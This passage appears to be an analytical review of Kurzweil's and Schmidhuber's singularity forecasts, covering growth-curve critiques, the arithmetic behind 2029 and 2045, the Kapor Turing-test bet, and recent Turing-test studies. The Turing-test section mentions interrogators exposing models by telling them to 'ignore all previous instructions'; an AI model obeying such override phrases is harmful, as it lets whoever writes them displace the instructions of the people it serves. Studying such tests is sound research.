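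### Curves that level off

An exponential trend may be the early part of an S-curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, raised this objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Myth*. He argues that natural growth eventually meets a limit, and that a chain of small S-curves can form one large S-curve. The joined curve Kurzweil relies on could therefore level off, as each of its parts did.

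Past data can hardly rule this out. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, falls short of a pure exponential by exactly the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. At one percent of the ceiling, the two curves differ by one percent, far too little to notice in computer price data. Someone could observe a century of smooth growth on such a curve without being able to tell where it would level off.

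In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Bess objects to the broader claim about progress. Kurzweil wrote that people would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. Bess accepts this for the sake of argument and finds that continuing the sequence soon leads to absurd results.

Kurzweil agrees that growth must end somewhere. He discusses the usual example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. But he argues that technology draws on different resources that are relatively unbounded, the tools produced by earlier stages and the ingenuity of people responding to changing markets. Matter and energy do limit computing, but he doesn't expect that limit to matter for a couple of centuries.

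In the comments on a 2005 review of the book, one reader objected that anyone who accepts a limit is then only guessing where it lies. Tyler Emerson, who defended the book, cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 operations a second, which leaves enormous room for improvement. The objector called this highly speculative but conceded that it was a much better argument than pointing to a century of past growth. Lloyd's figure is an answer to the claim that physical limits must soon stop computers from improving. But engineers cannot learn from it how to approach the limit or what each step would cost, and practical obstacles could end the trend much earlier.

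### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised a different problem in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would need software as well as faster hardware, and that writing this software required a scientific understanding of human thought. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of their "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they discover more detail to explain, and they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it.

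Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that month. He argued that Allen had exaggerated the complexity of the brain's design. The human genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes, so it cannot specify every connection separately, and much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He also denied that software lagged behind hardware, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that computers could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

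The genome argument shows that the instructions for building a brain are fairly short. The finished brain may still be hard to understand, because short rules can produce very complicated behaviour and a genome works only inside a cell and a growing body. The algorithm example is stronger evidence that software can improve quickly, although it concerns one well-defined kind of problem. Both men also assumed that brain science would matter a great deal, but developers have since built large language models without first explaining how people think. AI has therefore advanced by a route that largely avoids the brake as Allen described it.

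A more general version of the brake applies to all research, including research on chips. Suppose quadrupling computing power only doubles the rate of discovery. Computing power would still grow, but no longer exponentially. In the numerical case with fixed resources, it would reach 20 times its starting value after thirty years instead of 1,024 times, and about 63 times after sixty years instead of a million times.

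Kurzweil's own figures suggest that something like this has happened. In his main model, the growth rate of knowledge equals c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to spending. In the curve he fitted to the data, the growth rate rose 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, so spending on computing should have risen 3.4-fold too. According to the appendix, that spending was about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the leading machines were used to count census cards. Spending must have grown far more than the model implies. Either the extra money bought less and less progress, or the model leaves out something else that slowed progress. The trend continued because the growing effort more than offset the difficulty.

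Economists and AI researchers are now having the same argument about AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog *Noahpinion*, reports a finding by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. It also reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. Both can be true if better tools are speeding up research that is getting harder.

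### Cheap computing in an ordinary economy

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, the rest of the economy may not speed up. The economist John Quiggin made this point in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book published on a group blog. He reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026).

Quiggin took Moore's law seriously but saw little acceleration elsewhere. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. (A reader blamed the delay on contracts, since the publisher could have sent the text over the internet.) Americans also spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly.

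His main argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose the price falls a thousandfold over twenty years. If people buy a thousand times as much, the elasticity is 1 and their spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.2, they would buy about 4,000 times as much and spend four times the money. With an elasticity of 0.8, they would buy about 250 times as much, and spending would fall by three quarters.

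If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and more industries improve at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990, once signals became digital. A few years of such growth across the economy would upset most economic forecasts. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and hardly matters to growth, because people spend mostly on things that computers have not made cheaper. Growth stays near its usual rate only if the elasticity is very close to 1, and economists call this dependence on a single value a knife-edge.

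The reviewer, who signed as John Q, thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He suggested that it might stay close to 1 because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. AI may have this property too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computing used for training has multiplied. The comparison is only suggestive, since one point on the index has no fixed economic value.

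By late November 2026, Quiggin (2026) was applying the argument to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He wrote that information technology's share of the economy had stayed roughly constant for decades. He expected AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrived. Otherwise, AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely as they were, in which case most of the money invested in huge data centres would be lost. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure".

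In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity, which he defined as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise sharply. The outcome in his model depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as labour. If half the cost of a house is computing and the other half is bricks and bricklayers, making computing free cuts the total cost by at most half. Growth rises sharply only if computers can also replace much of the other half.

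In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. Labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and computers replace workers fairly easily. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, although the pace of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and Hanson reports that the best estimates contradicted four of them. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes for example that productivity growth was slowing down, whereas the model predicted it would speed up. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

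His tests are limited because the data are older than today's AI systems and because, in his own model, the acceleration starts slowly, so early figures could look ordinary. AI might also make it easier for machines to replace labour, by doing work that earlier computers could not do. Kurzweil made a similar argument in his 2005 questions and answers. He predicted that everything of importance would become information technology, and that in the 2020s people would use tabletop machines to make almost any product out of cheap raw materials. Such machines are not in general use, but if his prediction came true, there would be few bricks and bricklayers left to hold growth back.

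The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no acceleration in US economic growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. The growth figures count against the idea that cheaper computing soon speeds up everything else, though they do not contradict his record of computer prices.

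### Law, trend or hypothesis

Kurzweil defends the word "law" by comparing technology with a gas. Physicists can predict the temperature and pressure of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argues that the overall progress of information technology is likewise predictable, even though nobody can tell which company or product will succeed.

The comparison explains how a smooth trend can emerge from unpredictable events, but it does not show that the trend must continue. Physicists have tested the gas laws in many experiments and know the conditions under which they fail, whereas the history of computing has happened only once, with five paradigms. People in the computer industry, unlike molecules, also watch the trend and plan around it. Kurzweil's essay mentions the view of Randy Isaac of IBM that Moore's law is a set of industry expectations and goals. If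 Isaac is even partly right, chips improved on schedule because companies invested enough to keep to it, and the improvement could stop when the investment was no longer profitable.

Critics also object to how widely Kurzweil applies the law. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a supposed proof that the singularity is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* treats disagreements over whether AI will transform society as largely philosophical disputes about the history and future of technical change. That description fits the broad claim about all technology better than the claim about the price of computing, which is measurable.

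The long fall in the price of computing is an impressive trend. It lasted through four changes of technology and has continued since Kurzweil wrote about it, though the doubling time for computing power per dollar has not shrunk as his formula predicted. The feedback loops he describes are a reasonable hypothesis about the cause, since engineers use computers to design computers. However, his equations greatly overstate how much extra spending speeds up progress. The claim that all technology must follow the same pattern is a much weaker hypothesis, and the economic record so far gives it little support.

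"Law" is too strong a word here, partly because Kurzweil's theory can accommodate almost any slowdown. If computing stopped getting cheaper for ten years, Modis could say that the large S-curve had levelled off, but Kurzweil could say that the next paradigm was late, because his theory sets no limit on the delay.

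## How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2005 he added 2045 as the date of the singularity. In 2024 he repeated both dates and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". To get these dates from a trend in the price of computing, he also has to decide how much computing is enough. He starts from the capacity of one human brain for 2029 and requires a billion times the capacity of all human brains together for 2045.

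### The arithmetic behind 2045

AI Impacts traces the figures behind the billionfold comparison to a few pages of the 2005 book. Of the numbers below, the capacity of one brain and the yearly total can be calculated from the others.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| One human brain | 10^16 calculations per second |
| All human brains (10^10 people) | 10^26 calculations per second |
| What $1,000 will buy in the mid-2040s | 10^26 calculations per second |
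| Yearly spending on computing | $10^12, or a billion times $1,000 |
| Capacity produced in one year | 10^35 calculations per second |
| That capacity divided by all human brains | 10^9, or a billion |

The figure of 10^16 is the top of Kurzweil's range for one brain, which starts at 10^14. He also rounds the world's population up to ten billion, from about 6.5 billion in 2005. Both choices raise the target and delay the date. Here he puts the world's spending on computing at more than $10^11 a year in 2005, reaching $10^12 by 2030, but in the appendix to the same book he puts it at about $10^12 already. The discrepancy matters little, because computing that doubles every year grows tenfold in just over three years.

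The same steps produce his forecast for the early 2030s. He expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second by then, so a trillion dollars would buy 10^26, enough to match all human brains once. The computing that $1,000 buys must then grow a billionfold by the mid-2040s. If he means 2032 and 2045, computing per dollar has to double about every five months for thirteen years. Kurzweil also allows for a yearly total as high as 10^29 in the early 2030s, which would require $1,000 to buy 10^20. Even from there, computing per dollar would have to double every eight months.

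In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink. The formula he fitted to his price data in 2001 has a shrinking doubling time and reaches 10^26 in late 2048.

### How far the date can move

Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that price-performance now doubles "about every sixteen months". At that pace, the capacity that $1,000 buys would grow from one brain to ten billion brains in about 33 doublings, or 44 years. The book also reports a 2.8-billionfold improvement between 1969 and 2016, which implies a doubling every 18 months and would lengthen the 44 years to 50.

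In 2023, $1,000 did not yet buy the capacity of one brain on his upper estimate of 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil told Science Friday, a radio programme, that the latest point on his price chart was 135 billion calculations per second. The chart shows what one dollar buys, so $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10^14, roughly one seventy-fourth of that estimate. If the point belongs to 2023, where the chart in his book ends, and capacity per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, it reaches the billionfold mark in about 2076. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

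| Assumption | Year in which industry reaches the mark |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figures, doubling every 16 months | 2076 |
| Spending of $10^13 a year instead of $10^12 | 2071 |
| 10^14 calculations per second for one brain | 2067 |
| A threshold of a million times all human brains | 2062 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 2062 |
| Doubling every 6.7 months | 2045 |
| A threshold equal to all human brains | 2036 |

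His forecast for the early 2030s is therefore only a few years too early, but the one for the mid-2040s is three decades too early. In 2045, at the 16-month pace, industry would produce about 125 times the capacity of all human brains. That would equal a billion times their capacity only if one brain performed about a billion calculations per second, one eight-millionth of Kurzweil's upper estimate. A lower estimate for the brain can make the date a decade or so earlier, but only much faster growth can bring it back to 2045.

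Slower growth also strengthens AI Impacts' objection that there is no particular reason to set the threshold at a billionfold. When computing per dollar doubles every five months, lowering the threshold a thousandfold makes the date only about four years earlier, so Kurzweil could reasonably treat the exact number as a detail. When doubling takes 16 months, the same change makes the date thirteen years earlier.

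The best defense of Kurzweil is that his calculation counts only hardware. *The Price of Progress* found that, with software included, the cost of achieving a given test score fell at least fivefold a year. If the cost of useful computing kept falling at that pace from 2023, the whole gap would close by about 2040, but the pace would have to hold for seventeen years. The comparison with the brain would also change meaning, since achieving the same test score for less money doesn't mean doing more calculations per second.

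### The grounds for 2029

Kurzweil expects both the hardware and the software for human-level AI to be ready by the end of the 2020s. The hardware was ready early. According to his 2024 book, a virtual machine that Google offered its cloud customers in 2023 could perform about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, some 2,600 times his upper estimate for the human brain. Nobody had human-level AI that year, so speed was not enough, as he had warned in 2005.

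Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had expected a machine to do what people do in 2029, and that it would need about a trillion calculations per second. He was discussing the chart of what one dollar buys, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar. That is 10^15 for $1,000, well within his range for one brain, whereas a trillion in total would be ten thousand times less than 10^16. If so, a brain's worth of computing should cost $1,000 in roughly 2029, or around 2027 at the 16-month pace.

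Kurzweil's argument is weaker on software than on hardware. He based the software part on brain research, and claimed in 2005 that scanner resolution was doubling every year and that databases of brain research were doubling at about the same rate. AI Impacts points out that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so he did not show that the software would be ready in time.

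Engineers then reached today's AI mostly without the brain scans, but Kurzweil's account of how this happened gives some support to forecasting from hardware. In 1964, as a high-school student, he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the Perceptron. It could recognise printed letters but failed when Kurzweil changed their size or font. Rosenblatt told him that feeding the output into further layers of the same kind would solve the problem, though he had not tried it. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than anyone had, so they became widely successful only in the mid-2010s. Since they had been held back by the lack of cheap computing, the 2029 date may turn out roughly right even though Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans.

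### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Turing left open how long his test should last and who should judge it, so a claim that a machine will pass by 2029 means little without agreed rules. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on rules in 2002, when they made the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's project for bets about the distant future. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to the winner's chosen charity.

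Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

- A committee of three appoints the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil or his representative has one seat, Kapor or his representative has another, and these two choose the third member.
- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
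- The people and the computer all try to seem human, and all of them may invent a life story.
- The judges then say of each candidate whether it is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three people.

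Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. The judges must be human, and neither they nor the human candidates may have machine help of any kind, so a judge may not ask another AI system for a second opinion. The human candidates must also be strangers to the judges.

A computer that imitated humans perfectly could still fail by chance. If each of the three judges had to guess which of the four candidates was the machine, at least two would pick correctly about 16 percent of the time. A full session has at least three trials, which should reduce the role of luck, but the rules do not state how many the computer must pass. The committee would have to settle that, and because each side has one seat, the third member could decide the bet.

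In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim this as a success for his prediction. He talked to the chatbot, found it lacking and published the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine properly passed the test.

### Machines that pass for human

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a study by two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in 2025 and added a longer test to the journal version, published in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine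 at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was human. An interrogator who cannot tell the difference will choose the machine half the time.

Jones and Bergen gave some models only information about the game and a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators were paying attention, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They analysed 1,023 five-minute games and later 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer games, so they used GPT-5 instead.

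| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. This can happen because they compared each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

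A result like this would not win the bet. Only a session under the committee's rules counts, and the conversations were also too short. The median game in the first two studies contained eight messages, while a judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate. More time may help the interrogators. Prolific participants chose Llama as the human in 65 percent of the five-minute games and 56 percent of the fifteen-minute games, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass.

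The judges would also differ. Jones and Bergen used ordinary participants, most of whom made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most successful interrogators typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Kapor's side would presumably look for judges who know such methods. But participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the machine, so choosing experts might help Kapor less than expected.

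In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a later Turing test with longer games, which they ran in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, partly because it had probably learned from far less Finnish than English and partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Thirty-six participants each questioned a person and the model, and saw both answers side by side. In their final verdicts, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

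Colloquial Finnish misled many judges. In 23 rounds, they explained their choice by saying that an answer was colloquial and so must have come from a person. They were right in only two of those rounds and wrong in fifteen, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they were less like the bet than their length suggests, because each participant was judging and answering at the same time and asked only about five questions on average. The sample was also so small, at 36, that this result could occur even if judges in general identified the human about two thirds of the time. Segersven and Henttonen mention that other versions of the test have given different results. In one among rock climbers, a language model got the sport's slang and facts right, but its answers about fear were unconvincing.

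These experiments also raise a doubt about what Kurzweil would have shown if he won. He expected that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities, and Jones and Bergen's results fit this, since interrogators were often right when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. The results give less support to his view that passing takes human-level intelligence. GPT-4.5 went from 36 to 73 percent when it received a persona, which changed how it presented itself but not its intelligence. Two hours of questions from capable judges would test reasoning and memory much more thoroughly, so the bet is a better test of intelligence than the short games. But it still rewards a machine for resembling a person, and a machine could match people at most intellectual work without resembling them.

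### How his earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, which give some idea of how far to trust his dates. He graded the 2009 predictions himself and counted 127 of 147 (86 percent) as correct. He said some of the others were partly right.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Nine volunteers worked with him directly, and a second group came through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

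| Predictions and graders | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | none | 14% |
| 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions and the volunteers' comes from vague wording. A statement that people use some device can mean that nearly everyone uses it or that a shop sells it, and Kurzweil would naturally choose the reading that favors him. The scores also depend on how one divides the text into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for the prediction about local roads. Many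 of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single mistake about hardware can make a whole group of them false.

Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance, since most of the statements were specific and many were bold. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Nobody had asked other people in 1999 to make or rate the same predictions, so the percentages don't show how much better he did than a well-informed contemporary.

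Kurzweil's mistakes follow a pattern that matters for 2029 and 2045. He predicted that by 2019 telephone calls would have three-dimensional images convincing enough to make the other person seem present, and that an artificial sense of touch would be fully convincing. Neither happened, and the carbon nanotube chips he expected did not arrive. Speech recognition and translation software did become good enough for everyday use, though some of it only just in time. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results in 2020 concluded that Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software.

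If that is right, his record supports 2029 more than 2045. Passing a Turing test now depends mainly on software, whereas the 2045 calculation needs hardware to improve far faster than it has, and the merger he expects by then needs nanotechnology inside the brain. Most of his failed predictions were too early rather than impossible, but that still counts against his dates.

### What other forecasters expect

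Kurzweil's date for human-level AI used to be unusually early. He recalls that many observers in 1999 thought a machine would never pass the Turing test, and he cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence only around 2060. Experts have been badly wrong even about near-term advances in AI. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio, who studies AI and the brain at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest tasks for a machine and estimated it was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it.

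Opinion has since moved toward Kurzweil. When he began drafting his 2024 book, the consensus on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, was between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it had moved to 2029, matching his prediction, and for a while afterwards it was as early as 2026 before moving later again. In July 2026, Kurzweil's date fell between two forecasts on Metaculus's list of questions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI): August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a more demanding standard.

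Other forecasters expect AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, gave 2047. The institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

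Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 may come from different definitions. The definition in the institute's survey requires a machine to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could win Kurzweil's bet by conversation alone and still fall short of that standard in surgery planning, accountancy or law. A forecaster could therefore expect Kurzweil to win in 2029 and AGI to arrive in 2050 without contradiction.

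No comparable set of forecasts exists for 2045, because these questions are about when a machine will match or outperform people, not when computing capacity will reach a billion times that of all human brains. Kurzweil calculated 2045 from the yearly output of hardware, so human-level AI in 2029 would make the later date more likely to be right only if the new machines made computing cheaper much faster than engineers do now.

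## Schmidhuber's Omega point and how its date is derived

Schmidhuber derives a date around 2040 from history alone, whereas Kurzweil's 2045 depends on a price trend, an estimate of the brain's capacity and a threshold. Schmidhuber lists turning points, notices that the intervals between them shrink by a constant factor, and calculates when they will reach zero. He has done this with three lists, one starting in 1623, one about 40,000 years ago and one at the Big Bang.

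### What Schmidhuber took from Teilhard

Teilhard de Chardin wanted to reconcile evolution with Christianity. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he described evolution as a rise in complexity that brings a rise in consciousness. In his account, matter produced life, which produced thought. As people spread over the planet and their societies grew together, they formed a layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected the noosphere to converge on a supreme point of consciousness, Omega.

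Omega is the last letter of the Greek alphabet, and in the Book of Revelation God is the Alpha and the Omega. Teilhard, who set no date for his Omega, identified it with Christ. He believed that it already exists and draws evolution toward itself, and that people who unite in it through love become more fully themselves.

Schmidhuber keeps little of Teilhard's Omega except the convergence. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) summarizes Teilhard's Omega as the point where humanity will reach its next level. Schmidhuber's account leaves out Christ, love, the union of minds, and the idea that Omega pulls history forward from the future. He adds a date and suggests that Omega may end the part of history that humans dominate, so the next level could belong to machines. He gives a light-hearted reason for choosing the word, which is that it sounds much better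 than "singularity" and "a bit like 'Oh my God.'"

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber uses "Omega point" and "historic singularity" for the same date, which he writes as Ω. He compares it with Ulam's idea and calls Vinge's technological singularity closely related. In a talk from the same year, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, he writes that the term "historic singularity" apparently comes from Ulam and that Vinge popularized it. (Ulam's published phrase was "essential singularity".) A magazine article, *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), likewise explains "Omega" as his name for what others call the singularity. The main difference from Kurzweil is that Ω is the date on which the intervals between turning points reach zero, whereas Kurzweil expects computing capacity to reach a very high but finite level in 2045.

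### Four moments in the history of computing

Schmidhuber's earliest list of what he considered the greatest moments in computing is in the conclusion to *The New AI* (2003), a technical report on learning algorithms. He used it to estimate how long the new theories in his field would take to have their full effect, and called his answer "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

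| Turning point | Date | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Schickard builds the first mechanical calculator | 1623 | |
| Charles Babbage conceives a programmable computer | 1834–1840 | 211–217 |
| Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing work out the limits of proof and computation; Konrad Zuse builds a working programmable computer | 1931–1941 | 91–107 |
| Tim Berners-Lee creates the World Wide Web | 1990 | 49–59 |

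Schmidhuber rounds the intervals to 200, 100 and 50 years. If they keep halving, the next ones last 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on, which puts the next turning points in 2015, 2027, 2033 and 2036. All the remaining intervals together last 50 years:

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 50

Adding 50 years to 1990 gives 2040. Whenever each interval is half the previous one, the time from the last turning point to Ω equals the time between the last two turning points.

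The rounding hides some uncertainty in the date. Using the midpoint of each range, 1837 and 1936, the intervals are 214, 99 and 54 years, so the second is 0.46 times the first and the third is 0.55 times the second. If each new interval is r times the one before, and the last known interval lasted d years, the remaining intervals add up to d × r/(1 − r) years. A ratio of 0.46 gives 2036, one half gives 2044, and 0.55 gives 2055. Schmidhuber also gives different dates within *New Millennium AI*, expecting the convergence "between 2030 and 2040" in the introduction and "around 2040" near the end.

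The list also depends on leaving out the move from relays to chips between 1941 and 1990. Schmidhuber excludes this because he regards it as predictable, incremental progress, whereas Kurzweil counts the changes of technology involved as separate paradigms.

### Infinitely many steps before 2040

An endless series of turning points can finish by a particular year for the same reason that infinitely many doublings fit under a hyperbolic curve: each interval uses up only half of the time that remains. In 2015 there are 25 years left, and after the next step 12.5. After n steps from 1990, the series has covered

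50 × (1 − 1/2^n) years.

This total gets arbitrarily close to 50 but stays below it after any finite number of steps. The twentieth turning point after 2015 would come about twelve and a half minutes before Ω, and infinitely many more would have to follow within those minutes.

Schmidhuber calls the speed-up exponential because the intervals between turning points shrink by a constant factor each time. Over calendar time, however, the number of turning points per year grows hyperbolically, with a vertical asymptote at Ω.

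### Forty thousand years in lifetimes

Three years later Schmidhuber extended the idea to all of human history. He took 80 years as a human lifetime, since many people have reached that age throughout recorded history even when the average was much lower. He counted back from Ω by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 (2^9) lifetimes. He says his turning points are the subjects of the major chapters in history books. With Ω at 2040, his rule gives the following dates.

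| Lifetimes before Ω | Date | Ten percent margin | What Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | ±4,100 years | Modern humans begin to colonize the world from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | ±2,050 years | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | ±1,020 years | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | ±510 years | Writing; Sumer and Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BC | ±260 years | Greek democracy and science; the Old Testament; major Asian religions |
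| 16 | 760 | ±130 years | Book printing in China; the spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | ±64 years | The Mongol Empire; ocean voyages; guns; European printing; the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | ±32 years | The Enlightenment; the first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | ±16 years | Combustion engines; cheap electricity; the germ theory of disease |
| 1 | 1960 | ±8 years | Commercial computers; spacecraft; the structure of DNA |
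| 1/2 | 2000 | ±4 years | Personal computers and the web; the end of the Cold War |
| 1/4 | 2020 | ±2 years | Forecast: many computers surpass the brain in raw computing power |
| 1/8 | 2030 | ±1 year | Question: will self-improving machines take off? |
| 1/16 | 2035 | ±6 months | Nothing yet |

Schmidhuber asks readers to allow each date an error "of not much more than 10 percent". The margins in the table apply this percentage to the distance from Ω, so the date for the colonization of the world may be off by four thousand years either way, but the turning point of 2020 by only two. A percentage suits a scale on which every interval is half the one before, because the margin is then the same fraction of every interval. The margins are also fairly generous, since an event placed at random on the scale would have about a 29 percent chance of falling inside one.

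Some of his events fit well. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, and the first satellite was launched in 1957, both within eight years of 1960. Two events in the row at 1400 fit less well. The Mongol Empire reached its greatest extent around 1279, which is 19 percent too far from Ω, and the Reformation began in 1517, which is 18 percent too close. Berners-Lee created the web in 1990, which matches the 2003 list exactly, but this list assigns it to the step at 2000, so its distance from Ω is off by 25 percent.

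In the abstract of an updated version of this list, Schmidhuber (2012) wrote that the intervals were "apparently converging to zero within the next few decades", then asked whether this impression came from the way people remember the past. In January 2012 he gave a talk, *When creative machines overtake man*, on why 40,000 years of history dominated by *Homo sapiens* would soon end.

### Dividing the age of the universe by four

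Schmidhuber says that he found a longer pattern in 2014. He starts with the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, and repeatedly divides by four. He sets out the pattern in the *Annotated History*, which he last revised in December 2025. The table gives the unrounded results.

| Divisions by four | Years before Ω | What Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 billion | The Big Bang |
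| 1 | 3.45 billion | Life on Earth |
| 2 | 863 million | Animal-like, mobile life |
| 3 | 216 million | Mammals |
| 4 | 54 million | Primates |
| 5 | 13.5 million | Hominids |
| 6 | 3.4 million | Stone tools |
| 7 | 842,000 | Controlled fire |
| 8 | 211,000 | Anatomically modern humans |
| 9 | 52,600 | Behaviourally modern humans, who begin to colonize the world |
| 10 | 13,200 | Agriculture and the first settlements |
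| 11 | 3,290 | A first population explosion, in the Iron Age |
| 12 | 823 | Guns and rockets in China |
| 13 | 206 | Improved steam engines, the telephone, artificial fertilizer |
| 14 | 51 | The end of the Cold War, cell phones, the web |
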